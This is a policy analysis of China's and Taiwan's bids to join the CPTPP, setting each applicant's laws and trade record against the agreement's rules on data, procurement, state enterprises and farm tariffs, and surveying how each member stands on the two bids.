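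China's best-known internet policy is its blocking of foreign websites, but it is harder to say which rule this might break. Article 14.10 covers consumers' access to online services, but it only commits members to "recognise the benefits" of access, subject to their own laws. A blocked company would have to rely on the data rule or on other chapters.

Both data rules allow restrictions that serve a legitimate public policy objective, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily, disguise protection or go further than the objective requires. A panel would decide whether China had met these conditions. Article 14.11 also begins by recognising that members may have their own requirements, but Public Citizen's *TPP Ecommerce Chapter Analysis* warns that this sentence does not override the duty to allow data transfers. RCEP's data article, which the NUS Centre for International Law (2023) reproduces,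 begins the same way, but it lets each government decide for itself whether its policy makes a restriction necessary. That is a large part of why China could accept it.

The security exception would help China more. Article 29.2 allows a member to take any measure "that it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Essential Security for the United States in TPP and Beyond* (2015) calls such language self-judging, meaning that the government using the exception decides whether it applies. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review a government's use of the WTO's similar exception, partly because that exception, unlike Article 29.2, lists the situations in which it applies.

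China could therefore defend much of its data law on security grounds once it was a member. Joining on that basis would be harder, because governments that want open data flows would gain little from a promise that China could suspend whenever it thought fit. Other members could also use the same security exception to keep Chinese telecoms equipment out of their networks.

### Government procurement

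Under Article 15.4, public bodies must treat bidders and goods from other members no worse than domestic ones. They must normally hold open tenders, and they may not impose offsets, which are conditions such as using local parts or transferring technology. According to Global Affairs Canada's text of Chapter 15, these duties apply only to the public bodies that a member lists and only to contracts above a certain value.

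China's procurement law requires public bodies to buy domestic goods unless they are unavailable or unreasonably expensive. Since January 2026, domestic products have also had a 20 per cent price advantage when they compete with imports. Goods that foreign companies make in China can qualify as domestic, but goods exported from Japan or Canada can't. Article 15.4 of the CPTPP would require China to exempt members' goods from the preference in every covered contract.

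China could change its procurement law fairly easily, but the list of public bodies that the rules would cover would be harder to agree on. China has been trying to join the WTO's separate procurement agreement since 2007, and by 2019 it had made seven offers. That agreement's members kept asking it to include more local governments and state-owned enterprises and to lower its contract-value thresholds. Nothing suggests that the CPTPP's members would accept less.

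### China's case that it is getting ready

China's commerce ministry has described its research on the agreement as "sufficient, holistic and profound", according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s CPTPP trade-pact aspirations bring vows for reform*. In 2023 the ministry said it had examined more than 2,300 of the agreement's provisions and identified the laws and regulations China would have to change. It has not published the full results, so outsiders can't compare its list of required changes with their own.

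The trials in free trade zones are easier to check. In December 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for Shanghai's zone to follow high-standard trade rules, and in July 2025 it ordered officials to extend 77 of the trial measures more widely. Yicai Global's *China Says CPTPP Accession Would Boost Member Economies and Global Trade* reports that officials have opened some telecoms services and cell and gene therapy to foreign companies in Pudong, the Shanghai district that contains much of the zone.

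Ma finds that four of the 77 measures directly concern state-owned enterprises. One calls for the agencies that hold the state's shares to act more like ordinary shareholders and less like administrators. Another requires government-designated monopolies to buy and sell based on commercial considerations. The other two cover better disclosure and proper payment for public services, so that the payment does not become a hidden subsidy.

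These are sensible steps, but none of the four limits non-commercial assistance, the part of Chapter 17 that China would find hardest. China's main tool for limiting it is the fair competition review, in which officials must check new policies for unfair advantages before adopting them. The government started the review in 2016 and gave it a stronger legal basis in 2024. It restricts tax breaks and subsidies for selected companies unless the law or the State Council allows them. As Ma concedes, it does not cover subsidies that state-owned enterprises give, or subsidies that affect foreign markets. Both exclusions would apply to the cheap loan to the pipe maker.

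Ma proposes a new review, normally lasting 60 days, of subsidies to Chinese companies operating abroad. The reviewers would make recommendations, and the bodies giving the subsidies would be expected to respond. This modest scheme is only a scholar's suggestion so far. Ma also lists the Party's leadership of state companies and the dominant role of public ownership among the principles that reform must uphold. Chapter 17 allows both, but foreign governments may doubt that a Party-led company will always put profit first.

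### The exceptions that Vietnam and Malaysia obtained

Chinese advocates like to point out that the CPTPP already includes a one-party state with a large state sector. Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, expects leniency from members that favour China's entry, and hints that Vietnam's state companies have got round the rules, according to China Policy's *Beijing bids to join CPTPP*. He has a point about the text, since Vietnam and Malaysia both joined on generous terms:

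| Subject | Vietnam | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| State companies below national level | No duty of commercial conduct or disclosure | The same |
| Particular state companies | Exceptions for listed activities | Exceptions for listed activities; two big savings funds and their companies largely exempt |
| Digital trade | Two years without disputes over existing limits on data flows, local storage and digital products | Two years without disputes over existing limits on data flows and digital products |
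| Value at which central government contracts for goods open to members | SDR 2 million, falling to SDR 130,000 after 25 years | SDR 1.5 million, falling to SDR 130,000 after seven years |
| Offsets in public contracts | Up to 40 per cent of the yearly value of covered contracts for ten years, then 30 per cent for 15 | Allowed for a transition period |

The contract values come from Global Affairs Canada's published schedules, and the figures for Vietnam's offsets come from Djaghe, a trade consultancy. Malaysia also got a two-year exemption from disputes over companies owned by Khazanah, its sovereign wealth fund, according to a footnote in the World Trade Institute's copy of the agreement.

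Vietnam also got extra time on labour. In side letters, the other members agreed not to withdraw trade benefits over labour complaints for three years, or for five if the complaint concerned freedom of association and collective bargaining. Vietnam then changed its labour code to allow workers' organisations outside the official union, though it has been very slow to let anyone register one. Its experience suggests that a one-party state can formally accept the labour rule, and that the other members may not press hard if it is slow to comply in practice.

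The founders could get such terms because they were still writing the agreement. Each government accepted others' exceptions in return for its own and could leave the talks if it got too few. Richer members also took exceptions. Japan, Canada and Australia exempted companies owned by their local governments from parts of Chapter 17, and Singapore protected companies owned by its sovereign wealth funds.

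The two benchmarks in the CPTPP Commission's 2019 decision leave a newcomer much less to bargain with. Ashok Mirpuri, then Singapore's ambassador in Washington, said in early 2019 that members were ready to accept newcomers "without lowering any standards", according to Caixin Global's *China Has Good Reasons to Join Pacific Trade Pact, but Obstacles Remain* (2019).

Under the same decision, China can ask for exceptions, but every member has to accept them. Applicants must submit lists of "non-conforming measures", meaning laws and practices that they want to keep despite the rules. These lists cover state-owned enterprises, among other subjects. On procurement, Article 15.5 allows transitional terms for developing countries if the other members agree. China still calls itself a developing country, but in September 2025 it said that it would no longer seek special treatment on that ground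 in new WTO negotiations, which makes it awkward to ask for such treatment in the CPTPP.

The size of China's economy, roughly 40 times that of Vietnam's, matters more than any of these legal points. An exception for Vietnamese state companies costs the other members a few sales, while the same exception for China could defeat much of the purpose of Chapter 17. The other members therefore have a reason to hold China to a stricter standard than Vietnam, even though doing so may be unfair.

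The rules may also tighten while China waits. The founders promised to hold talks within five years on extending Chapter 17 to companies owned by local governments. In November 2025 the CPTPP members told officials to finish developing new initiatives on state-owned enterprises, economic coercion and market-distorting practices.

### Does China keep its trade commitments?

Under the Auckland Principles, members are to consider an applicant's record as well as its laws. China's longest record is its quarter-century in the WTO, where other governments have brought about fifty complaints against it. China has lost most of the cases that went to a ruling, as governments that face complaints usually do.

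When China has lost WTO cases, it has generally changed the measure at issue. After losing a case over its limits on exports of rare earths (metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics), it ended its export quotas and duties in 2015. Weihuan Zhou concluded in a 2019 book that China had a good record of carrying out rulings, but often did no more than it had to. Like most CPTPP members, China has also joined the temporary appeals system that several WTO members set up after the United States disabled the WTO's appeals court.

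If China complies only minimally with trade rules, foreign companies may gain very little. In 2012 a WTO panel ruled against China's restrictions on foreign payment card companies. China changed its rules, but American Express did not get permission to process domestic payments until 2020, and Mastercard's joint venture did not get it until 2023. China also restricted rare earth exports again in April 2025, when it began to require export licences for seven of the elements, this time on security grounds. Other members would find such a measure very hard to challenge under the CPTPP, because its security exception lets each member decide for itself which measures its security requires.

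China's poor record of reporting subsidies to the WTO casts doubt on whether it would meet the much more detailed disclosure duties in Article 17.10 of the CPTPP. WTO members must report their subsidies regularly, but China did not submit its first report until 2006, more than four years after it joined, and did not include local government subsidies until 2016. In 2011 the United States took the unusual step of reporting some 200 Chinese programmes itself, and trading partners still complain that China's reports are incomplete.

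China's treatment of two CPTPP members has probably done more damage. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. The next month China put duties of 80.5 per cent on Australian barley, and within a year it had added duties of up to 218 per cent on Australian wine, a trade worth more than A$1 billion a year. It also blocked or delayed coal, cotton, timber, lobsters and beef from some abattoirs, often without a published order. The Australian government valued the affected exports at about A$20 billion a year. China gave technical reasons, such as pests and dumping (selling abroad below the normal price), but few people in Canberra believed that so many problems had appeared at once.

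Australia challenged the barley and wine duties at the WTO. China lifted the barley duties in August 2023, before the panel published a ruling, and the wine duties in March 2024. By the end of 2024, it had removed nearly all the other barriers.

China also stopped all seafood imports from **Japan** on 24 August 2023, the day Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant into the sea. Japan had sold China about 87 billion yen (some $600 million) of seafood the year before. The International Atomic Energy Agency had found that the release met international safety standards. In June 2025 China agreed to reopen its market to seafood from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures, and the first scallops arrived that November.

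Two weeks later China again stopped importing Japanese seafood. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had just said in parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said Japan had not supplied promised safety documents, but added that after Takaichi's remarks there would be no market for Japanese seafood anyway. The halt was still in force in early 2026.

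Global Affairs Canada explains that the CPTPP forbids members to restrict each other's imports except in limited circumstances. The agreement also requires a scientific basis for food safety measures. If China had been a member, other members could have challenged most of these restrictions. But existing agreements already covered the goods and did not prevent the restrictions. China's 2015 trade agreement with Australia had cut its wine tariff to zero, and both China and Japan belonged to RCEP when the seafood ban began. It took Australia more than three years to get the barley duties removed. A CPTPP case might go faster, but exporters could still lose several seasons of sales.

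### Would negotiations make China reform?

People who want the members to open talks point to China's entry to the WTO, as reformers in Beijing do, and don't usually claim that China is ready. East Asian Institute (2022), a Singapore research centre, also made this comparison. China revised thousands of laws and regulations to join the WTO, and foreign companies gained real access to a market that had been largely closed.

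The entry procedure also gives members some protection, because China would have to change its laws first and collect the benefits afterwards.

Sceptics reply that this works only for changes written into law. Members can easily verify a new procurement law, but it's much harder to prove that a state bank has stopped favouring state companies, or that a union official is free to disagree with the Party. Once China had joined, members could bring disputes against it, but the CPTPP has no procedure for expelling a member, and China could veto stricter rules. Market reform in China also slowed a few years after it joined the WTO, which makes that precedent less encouraging.

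Both sides seem to be partly right. Talks could plausibly produce better procurement rules, clearer limits on data exports and more disclosure by state companies, since Chinese officials are already working on much of this. Limits on cheap state credit would be harder to win, because the banks are one of the government's main ways of steering the economy. China has shown almost no sign of movement on independent unions, and the members could probably expect no more than Vietnam gave them.

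China could also improve its case without waiting for a working group or getting any member's consent. It could publish its review of the agreement, extend its fair competition review to lending by state-owned banks, report its subsidies to the WTO in full and resume imports of Japanese scallops. Members would learn more about its intentions from these steps than from another statement of willingness to join.

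## Could Taiwan meet the rules, and does its status allow it to join?

Taiwan is already much closer to the CPTPP's rules than China is. It has independent trade unions and few state-owned enterprises, and it doesn't censor the internet. It could probably comply with the rules, though opening its farm markets would be painful. Unlike China, Taiwan also faces the question of whether a government that most of the world does not recognise can join at all. Nothing in the agreement's text makes it ineligible.

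### The laws Taiwan has already changed

Taiwan started preparing in 2014, while the TPP talks were still going on. Officials compared the agreement's obligations with domestic law and listed the conflicts, an exercise they called a gap analysis. By 2020 they had found gaps in twelve laws, and the legislature had dealt with eight of them. The Government of Taiwan's *Taiwan and the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020) describes the eight changes:

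| Law | Change |
|---|---|
| Three fisheries laws | Measures against overfishing and excess fishing capacity |
| Pharmaceutical Affairs Act | Protection for test data on new uses of existing medicines; a patent check before copies go on sale |
| Agro-pesticides Management Act | Ten years of protection for test data on farm chemicals, up from eight |
| Plant Variety and Plant Seed Act | Plant breeders' rights over more kinds of plant |
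| Cosmetic Hygiene and Safety Act | No more permit numbers on labels |
| Postal Act | A definition of the post office's monopoly by value or weight |

The change on farm chemicals gives the company that tested a pesticide two more years before a rival can rely on its data to get a copy approved. Taiwan went beyond the CPTPP's requirements on medicines by protecting data on new uses of existing drugs. The TPP required this protection, but the CPTPP's founders suspended that article.

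Three of the remaining changes, to the patent, copyright and trademark laws, were harder to pass. Taiwanese drugmakers thought the patent bill favoured big foreign companies, and the government withdrew it after some ruling-party lawmakers took their side, an official told the Taipei Times (2021). Lawmakers from the same party also had misgivings about the copyright bill. Officials felt more confident once Taiwan had applied, and the legislature passed all three bills on 15 April 2022. According to the Taipei Times (2022), the parties had already agreed to them, so the bills went to the floor without cross-party negotiations.

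The patent change concerns generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines. When a generic company applies for a permit, it may declare that its product does not infringe a valid patent. The patent holder can now sue then, instead of waiting until the copy is on sale. If the patent holder doesn't sue in time, the generic company can ask a court for a ruling that protects it from a lawsuit after launch. Prosecutors can also now bring some copyright cases without a complaint from the owner. According to the Taiwan Intellectual Property Office's *Bid to Join CPTPP*, this applies only to exact digital copies of paid works, and only if the damage exceeds NT$1 million (about $34,000 at the time).

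The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *The CPTPP Bids of China and Taiwan* counts eleven laws and says Taiwan had amended them all by April 2022. The count seems to omit the twelfth item on the government's list, a draft law against junk mail.

This is Taiwan's own assessment of its laws, and the members might find gaps that Taipei missed or preferred not to list. Labour is a likely area for such gaps. The Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, considers Taiwan much closer to the standards than China but calls for "badly needed reforms to its labor market". In 2020 the US Department of Labor added fish caught by Taiwan's distant-water fleet to its list of goods made with forced labour, because of how some boats treated their migrant crews. The Taiwanese government's summary of its fisheries reforms mentions overfishing but not working conditions on board.

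### Procurement, state companies and existing trade agreements

Taiwan joined the WTO's government procurement agreement in 2009, which China has been trying to join since 2007. Taiwan's public bodies therefore already open many of their contracts to foreign bidders under rules much like the CPTPP's. According to the WTO's latest review of Taiwan's trade policy, Taiwan still uses offsets and price preferences to help local industry, but only in contracts outside that agreement. CPTPP members would probably ask Taiwan to open more of those contracts.

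State-owned enterprises shouldn't be a big obstacle either. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada counts about 15, mostly utilities and primary producers such as Taiwan Power and Taiwan Sugar, and few of them do much business abroad. The WTO notes, however, that state companies still have a large role in energy and that Taiwan has yet to open electricity and gas fully to competition. Taiwan Power has lost a lot of money by selling electricity below cost, and the government has covered part of the losses. That probably wouldn't break the CPTPP's subsidy rule, because Taiwan's grid isn't connected to any other, so foreign power companies seem unlikely to lose sales.

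Taiwan already has trade agreements with two CPTPP members, New Zealand (in force since December 2013) and Singapore (since April 2014). The New Zealand agreement is more useful evidence of whether Taiwan could meet CPTPP rules, because New Zealand exports the kind of food that Taiwan protects and because the agreement has chapters on labour and the environment. Taiwan agreed to free trade in New Zealand's liquid milk, a sensitive product, but the last restrictions ended only in 2025, after twelve years. The agreement also excluded rice, which New Zealand could easily accept because it doesn't grow any. Australia and Vietnam export rice and might be less willing to accept such an exclusion.

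Britain signed an Enhanced Trade Partnership with Taiwan in 2023 and added agreements on digital trade, investment, and energy and net-zero emissions in 2025. The partnership does not cut tariffs, but Michael Reilly, the former British representative in Taipei, sees it as a step toward the CPTPP and a possible model for Japan, Canada and Australia, according to Newtalk.

### Farm tariffs

Taiwan would have to give up the most in agriculture. In 2023 its tariffs averaged 17.6 per cent on farm products and 5.1 per cent on everything else, according to the WTO. *CPTPP Membership for Taiwan* (Lee 2022) reports much lower averages when tariffs are weighted by imports, at 9.44 per cent for farm products and 1.49 per cent for manufactured goods. The weighted averages are lower partly because very high tariffs keep products out, so those products hardly count. The lower farm figure therefore understates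 how much protection Taiwanese farmers would lose.

Lee, who works at a Taipei research centre on trade agreements, calculates that CPTPP members remove tariffs on all manufactured goods and 96.2 per cent of farm products on average. Taiwan's agriculture ministry has identified 20 sensitive products, including rice, peanuts, garlic, pineapples, mangoes, bananas, chicken and pork belly. High tariffs protect these products, as do tariff-rate quotas (a low tariff up to a fixed quantity and a much higher one beyond it) and extra duties that Taiwan can impose when imports surge or prices fall.

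The ministry promised farmers that Taiwan would negotiate for as much protection as it could get. Such promises are normal for an agriculture ministry, but this one doesn't fit well with the benchmark that applicants' market access offers be of the highest standard. Taiwan could point to Japan, which removed tariffs on only about 32 per cent of its farm tariff lines when the agreement took effect. Japan is phasing out others over periods of up to 20 years and has kept lasting protection for rice. But Japan got those terms as a founder, when it was by far the largest economy left in the group.

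Long transition periods look achievable, and they might be enough. Most Taiwanese farms are small family businesses with ageing owners, so if a tariff fell over 15 or 20 years, some owners would retire before the full cut took effect. The cuts might still be unpopular. After Costa Rica's withdrawal, members will presumably want to know whether Taiwan's government could win domestic approval for a farm deal.

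Finished cars are the only industrial product that Taiwan treats as sensitive, and it charges a 17.5 per cent tariff on them. Japan would certainly ask about that. Services are less of a worry, though Taiwan would have to negotiate over some limits. The Taipei Times describes one of these, a 49 per cent cap on direct foreign shareholdings in public telecoms networks. CPTPP members can list such restrictions as exceptions if the other members agree, and Canada also limits foreign control of its large telecoms companies.

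### Food safety and the Fukushima ban

Taiwan's politicians have at times struggled to accept the science-based food safety rules that the CPTPP requires, because voters care a great deal about food and the opposition can force a referendum on the issue.

The dispute that mattered most for the bid was with Japan. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Taiwan banned food from five Japanese prefectures: Fukushima, Ibaraki, Tochigi, Gunma and Chiba. President Tsai Ing-wen's government wanted to relax the ban after it took office in 2016, but the opposition Kuomintang, or KMT, put the question to a referendum. On 24 November 2018, about 78 per cent of voters chose to keep the ban. The result bound the government for two years, and Japan's foreign minister, Taro Kono, warned that it could hurt Taiwan's chances of joining the CPTPP.

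The government waited until after it had applied to join the CPTPP to lift the ban. It announced the change on 8 February 2022, and a cabinet spokesman cited Taiwan's wish to join the agreement, as DW's *Taiwan ends Fukushima food import ban after 11 years* (2022) reports. The ban was partly lifted later that month. Importers had to provide certificates of origin, and food from the five prefectures also needed a radiation report. Taiwan still refused some products, including mushrooms and the meat of wild animals.

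Taiwan admitted those products on 25 September 2024, provided they were legal to sell in Japan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Further Lifts Import Restrictions on Fukushima Food Products from Japan*. In September 2025 it proposed dropping the remaining paperwork, and it did so on 21 November 2025 after 60 days of public comment. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Lifting of Import Restriction Measures on Japanese Food Products by Taiwan* (2025) confirms that this ended all the restrictions.

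By then there was little scientific case for keeping the restrictions. Between February 2022 and July 2025, Taiwanese inspectors checked more than 21,700 batches from the five prefectures and found none that broke the safety limits, Taiwan News reports. Of the 53 countries and territories that had restricted Japanese food after the accident, 49 had already stopped. The legal case against the restrictions was less clear than the scientific one. In 2019 the WTO's appeals judges threw out a ruling against South Korea's similar ban because of errors in the panel's reasoning, though they did not find that the ban was justified.

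Taiwan ended its last restrictions on Japanese food imports on the day that CPTPP ministers in Melbourne passed it over. Taiwan's decision came too late to affect that meeting and may not have been meant to. The Star's *Taiwan lifts all restrictions on food imports from Japan* (2025) presents it as a show of support for Tokyo, just after reports that China would again stop buying Japanese seafood. Lifting the restrictions still removed the clearest complaint any member had about Taiwan's trade practices.

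American pork caused a similar dispute. Taiwan agreed to admit pork containing traces of ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs leaner, from January 2021. Opponents forced a referendum that December to ban it again and lost by about 51 per cent to 49. Lee treats this vote and the opening to Japanese food as signs of a consensus in Taiwan on science-based trade rules, though such a close vote is weak evidence of consensus.

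### Does Taiwan fully qualify?

Tsuyoshi Kawase, a professor of international economic law at Sophia University in Tokyo, told the *Mainichi Shimbun* in November 2026 that Taiwan fully satisfied the conditions. He called Taiwan a model pupil of the WTO but acknowledged that it still had to settle market access for some farm products and services, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. He asked which of the other applicants could meet the conditions if Taiwan couldn't.

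Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Francois Wu, also told legislators in November 2025 that Taiwan already met the Auckland Principles, according to the Taipei Times. He has an obvious interest in saying this, so Kawase's opinion is better evidence.

The WTO's review partly supports Kawase, since it finds that Taiwan has a strong record of reporting its trade measures. But it also finds six products on which Taiwan's tariffs appear to exceed the limits it promised, and import bans on roughly 2,500 products that apply only to goods from China. China's commerce ministry concluded in December 2023 that these bans were an unfair trade barrier. Its legal argument is reasonable, because WTO members are not supposed to single each other out in this way, though Taiwan could try to defend the bans on security grounds. The bans wouldn't break the CPTPP's rules unless China also joined, but they weaken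 the record that members are supposed to consider under the Auckland Principles.

Taiwan's recent history lends some support to Reilly's doubts about whether its commitment would last. In 2014 student protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for more than three weeks to stop an agreement on trade in services with China, and Taiwan never ratified it. The Fukushima referendum limited what the government could do on an issue that Japan cared about, and the drugmakers delayed the patent bill.

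But the student protesters were worried about dependence on China, which joining the CPTPP is supposed to reduce. All the parties backed the intellectual property laws in 2022. The KMT hasn't opposed the bid, and one of its legislators, Hsu Chiao-hsin, pressed Wu about the bid's slow progress. The consensus in favour of joining looks fairly solid, but nobody has tested it against an actual schedule of tariff cuts on chicken and rice. Taiwan's government can't easily test it alone, because there is no schedule to debate until the members start negotiating.

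### Why Taiwan applied as a customs territory

Taiwan's government calls its state the Republic of China. Applying under that name would have meant asking the CPTPP's members (eleven then, twelve now), which all recognise Beijing, to deal with a second China. Its WTO name, the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", avoids this by listing the islands where its customs rules apply: Taiwan itself, the Penghu islands in the Taiwan Strait, and Kinmen and Matsu, two small groups just off the Chinese coast.

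The term "separate customs territory" comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 agreement that the WTO later absorbed. Article XXXIII of the GATT let a government join on behalf of a territory that had full autonomy in its external trade, even if the territory was not a state. Taiwan has that autonomy because it sets its own tariffs, runs its own customs service and signs its own trade agreements. It applied to join the GATT on this basis in January 1990. Hong Kong, which is not a state, has belonged to both the GATT and the WTO.

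Article 5 of the CPTPP uses the same term, so Lee sees no legal uncertainty about Taiwan's right to apply. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada agrees.

### Beijing's objection and the replies to it

Beijing's one-China principle holds that there is only one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the People's Republic is its sole legal government. Chinese diplomats conclude from this that Taiwan can't join official agreements on its own. They made this argument to Britain in a November 1989 note, preserved in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Taiwan's Application for the Membership of GATT* (1989). As a province of China, they wrote, Taiwan had "no right to accede to GATT on its own".

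In those years, however, Beijing was willing to have Taiwan considered as a customs territory of China, but only if Beijing approved and only after China had regained its own seat. Hong Kong had joined the GATT in roughly this way in 1986, sponsored by Britain, which then ruled it.

One reply is that Article 5 of the CPTPP does not require a customs territory to have a sponsor or get another government's permission. This is a good answer to the claim that Taiwan is ineligible, but Article 5 doesn't give Taiwan a right to join.

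Another reply is that admitting a customs territory does not mean recognising a state. Pittman and Dade, writing for the Canada West Foundation, argue that Canada could support Taiwan on this basis and still respect its one-China policy. They call this "partial accession" rather than full membership, but that term is misleading. The agreement defines a "Party" as any state or separate customs territory for which it is in force, so Taiwan would have the same rights as Japan or Canada, including the right to block decisions. Beijing may well dislike Taiwan having equal rights more than it dislikes the name Taiwan joins under.

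The members' own policies on China also leave them some room to admit Taiwan. They all recognise the People's Republic, but not all of them have accepted its claim to Taiwan. Australia "acknowledges" the claim, Canada "takes note" of it, and Japan "understands and respects" it. The Lowy Institute's *Enhancing Australia's Taiwan ties* argues that Australia has made too little use of this ambiguity and should support Taiwan's bid. In 2013, New Zealand and Singapore signed trade agreements with Taiwan under the customs-territory name without changing their policies on China.

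Beijing did not prevent either agreement. Taiwan then had a KMT president who was on good terms with Beijing, which suggests that Beijing's objection depends at least partly on who governs Taiwan and not only on its legal status. Better legal arguments would do little to change that. Wu made a similar point when he told legislators that meeting the criteria doesn't necessarily get a country what it wants in diplomacy.

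### How the WTO admitted both

Taiwan's best precedent is its entry into the WTO, but Beijing can use that precedent too. China had asked in 1986 to resume its place in the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, and its diplomats did not want Taiwan to get in first. After more than two years of talks, the GATT's members reached a compromise with China's cooperation, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

The GATT Council set up a working party on Taiwan's application on 29 September 1992. At the same meeting, the Council's chairman said everyone acknowledged that there was only one China, according to SUNS's *GATT COUNCIL ESTABLISHES WORKING PARTY ON ACCESSION OF "CHINESE TAIPEH* (1992). Taiwan would be called "Chinese Taipei" for short. China's and Taiwan's applications would proceed in parallel, but the Council would adopt China's terms of entry before it examined Taiwan's, as an Irish parliamentary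 record explains (Oireachtas, 1994).

The members kept to this order nine years later. WTO ministers meeting in Doha approved China's terms on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's on 11 November. China became a member on 11 December and Taiwan on 1 January 2002. Because the approvals were only a day apart, China was not yet a member when ministers decided on Taiwan and so could not object.

The arrangement probably delayed Taiwan by a few years. Taiwan settled its terms with the United States in February 1998, but China did not do so until November 1999 and then needed almost two more years to finish negotiating with everyone else. In return, Taiwan got a working party and could negotiate while it waited.

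CPTPP members have made no such arrangement public. Lee warned in 2022 that Beijing might ask for a stricter version, in which the members would not give Taiwan a working group until they had agreed to give China one. That would be a worse deal than Taiwan got in 1992, and it would tie Taiwan's application to China's, which is much harder. Taiwan could not start negotiating over chicken and rice until the members were satisfied about China's state-owned banks and trade unions.

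## What do the members want, and who might block?

None of the twelve members has announced that it would block China or Taiwan, and none has much reason to, since a government that dislikes a bid can simply not act on it. Supporters of a bid also gain little by confronting members that disagree. Outsiders have to infer members' positions from old ministerial remarks, communiqués from state visits, and Taiwanese officials' accounts of what members tell them in private.

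On that evidence, Japan and several of its allies stand in China's way, and members with close ties to Beijing probably stand in Taiwan's.

### Where each member stands

In this table, (R) marks a position reported by someone other than the member, and (I) marks one inferred from the member's conduct or other policies. Unmarked entries are based on the member's own statements. Dates show when the latest clear statement or signal was made.

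| Member | China's bid | Taiwan's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Doubtful: ministers questioned China's readiness, September 2021 | Favourable: welcomed the bid, September 2021; still supportive, November 2025 (R) |
| Australia | Wary: wanted China to talk to its ministers first, September 2021 | Undecided: will consider any economy's bid, November 2022 |
| Canada | Unlikely to agree (I): ruled out a trade agreement with China, January 2026 | No clear position (I) |
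| Mexico | Unlikely to agree (I): raised tariffs on Chinese goods, January 2026 | No clear position (I) |
| United Kingdom | Probably wary (I) | Favourable, November 2025 (R) |
| New Zealand | Neutral in public (I) | Neutral in public (I) |
| Singapore | Favourable, April 2023 | No clear position (I) |
| Malaysia | Favourable, April 2025 | Probably unfavourable (I): endorsed Beijing's claim to Taiwan, April 2025 |
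| Vietnam | Favourable if China meets the standards, December 2023 | Probably unfavourable (I) |
| Brunei | Favourable, February 2025 (R) | No clear position (I) |
| Chile | Favourable, 2021 (R) | No clear position (I) |
| Peru | Favourable, November 2024 (R) | No clear position (I) |

Support for China's bid is probably weaker than the table suggests. Beijing likes its partners to endorse the bid in joint statements, and a member that expects Japan to object can give that endorsement without having to open its own market.

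Taiwan may have more support than the table shows. According to 三立新聞網, its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, told legislators in October 2026 that some members had informally blamed the "China factor" for the lack of talks, and that some governments back Taiwan but can't say so. His deputy, Chen Ming-chi, complained that some members were resisting Taiwan's entry. Both men have an interest in presenting the situation this way, and neither said which countries he meant.

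### Japan

Japan matters most to both bids. It has the largest economy in the agreement, kept the talks going after the United States left, and has backed Taiwan more openly than any other member. Toshimitsu Motegi, then foreign minister, welcomed Taiwan's application almost immediately. A few days earlier, Taro Aso, then finance minister, had publicly questioned whether China was ready to join.

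Japan already favoured Taiwan's bid and doubted China's, so its public position doesn't seem to have changed much since its dispute with Beijing began in November 2025, after Sanae Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan. The dispute may have had more effect on what Japan is willing to do.

Taiwan had asked Japan, its closest supporter, to propose a working group on its behalf. Deputy foreign minister Francois Wu told legislators after the Melbourne meeting that he believed Japan might have done so, the Taipei Times reported. But Vivian Lien, who runs the ministry's department for international economic affairs, said the ministry didn't know whether any member had made the proposal, so outsiders can't be confident either way.

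The quarrel gives Japan reasons both for and against championing Taiwan's bid. China is already restricting trade with Japan, so Tokyo has less to lose by backing Taiwan. But Japanese fishermen want their Chinese customers back, and sponsoring Taiwan would make that harder. The effect on China's bid is easier to predict, because a Japanese prime minister would struggle to explain why China deserved a working group while it was refusing Japanese scallops. China's chances have probably fallen by more than Taiwan's have risen.

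Japan's most visible gain at the Hanoi meeting in November 2026 was an agreement that it would host a new CPTPP support office. Jiji Press's *CPTPP Members Agree to Set Up Support Office in Japan* (2026) reports that the office will schedule meetings and manage documents, and that the members hope to open it in 2027. Hosting the office gives Japan no extra say over who joins.

### Australia, Canada and Mexico

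In 2021 Australia complained that Chinese ministers were refusing to speak to their Australian counterparts. Dan Tehan, then trade minister, pointed out that ministers would have to discuss matters raised by China's bid. In February 2022 an Australian parliamentary committee advised the government to encourage Taiwan's bid, but it wanted China to end its coercive trade measures before Australia supported opening talks with Beijing.

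China has since lifted nearly all those measures, so Australia has lost its simplest reason to refuse. Its government still hasn't endorsed the bid.

Australia has been hesitant about Taiwan too. In November 2022 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that the CPTPP was for recognised nation-states, which would have ruled Taiwan out. The agreement's text contains no such requirement. Albanese then said that Australia would consider any economy's application on its merits. Three years later a legislator asked Wu whether China had influenced Australia's decision, as chair, not to set up a group for Taiwan. Wu thought it likely, according to the Taipei Times, though Australia could not have made that decision alone.

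Canada has a trade agreement in force, signed or under negotiation with every CPTPP applicant except China and Taiwan, according to a table in the Library of Parliament's *The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2026). The table covers all eleven governments, including Britain, that had formally asked to join since 2021.

Canada should want both to join on purely commercial grounds, because it aims to double its trade outside the United States over the next decade. But its trade minister, Maninder Sidhu, spoke in Hanoi of "trusted partners", and Global Affairs Canada reports that he stressed keeping standards high as membership grows. Taiwan could fit that description more easily than China, and American pressure gives Canada a further reason to keep its distance from China.

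Mexico looks like the least noticed obstacle to China's bid. In January 2026 it raised tariffs to as much as 50 per cent on more than 1,400 kinds of goods from countries with which it has no trade agreement. China is the main target. If China joined the CPTPP, Mexico would have to phase out most of the protection these tariffs give its car, steel and textile makers.

The same tariffs apply to Taiwan, but Mexico has less to fear from Taiwan. Taiwanese companies assemble AI servers in Mexico for American customers, and Taiwan doesn't export cheap cars. Mexico could plausibly accept Taiwan if somebody else did the diplomatic work.

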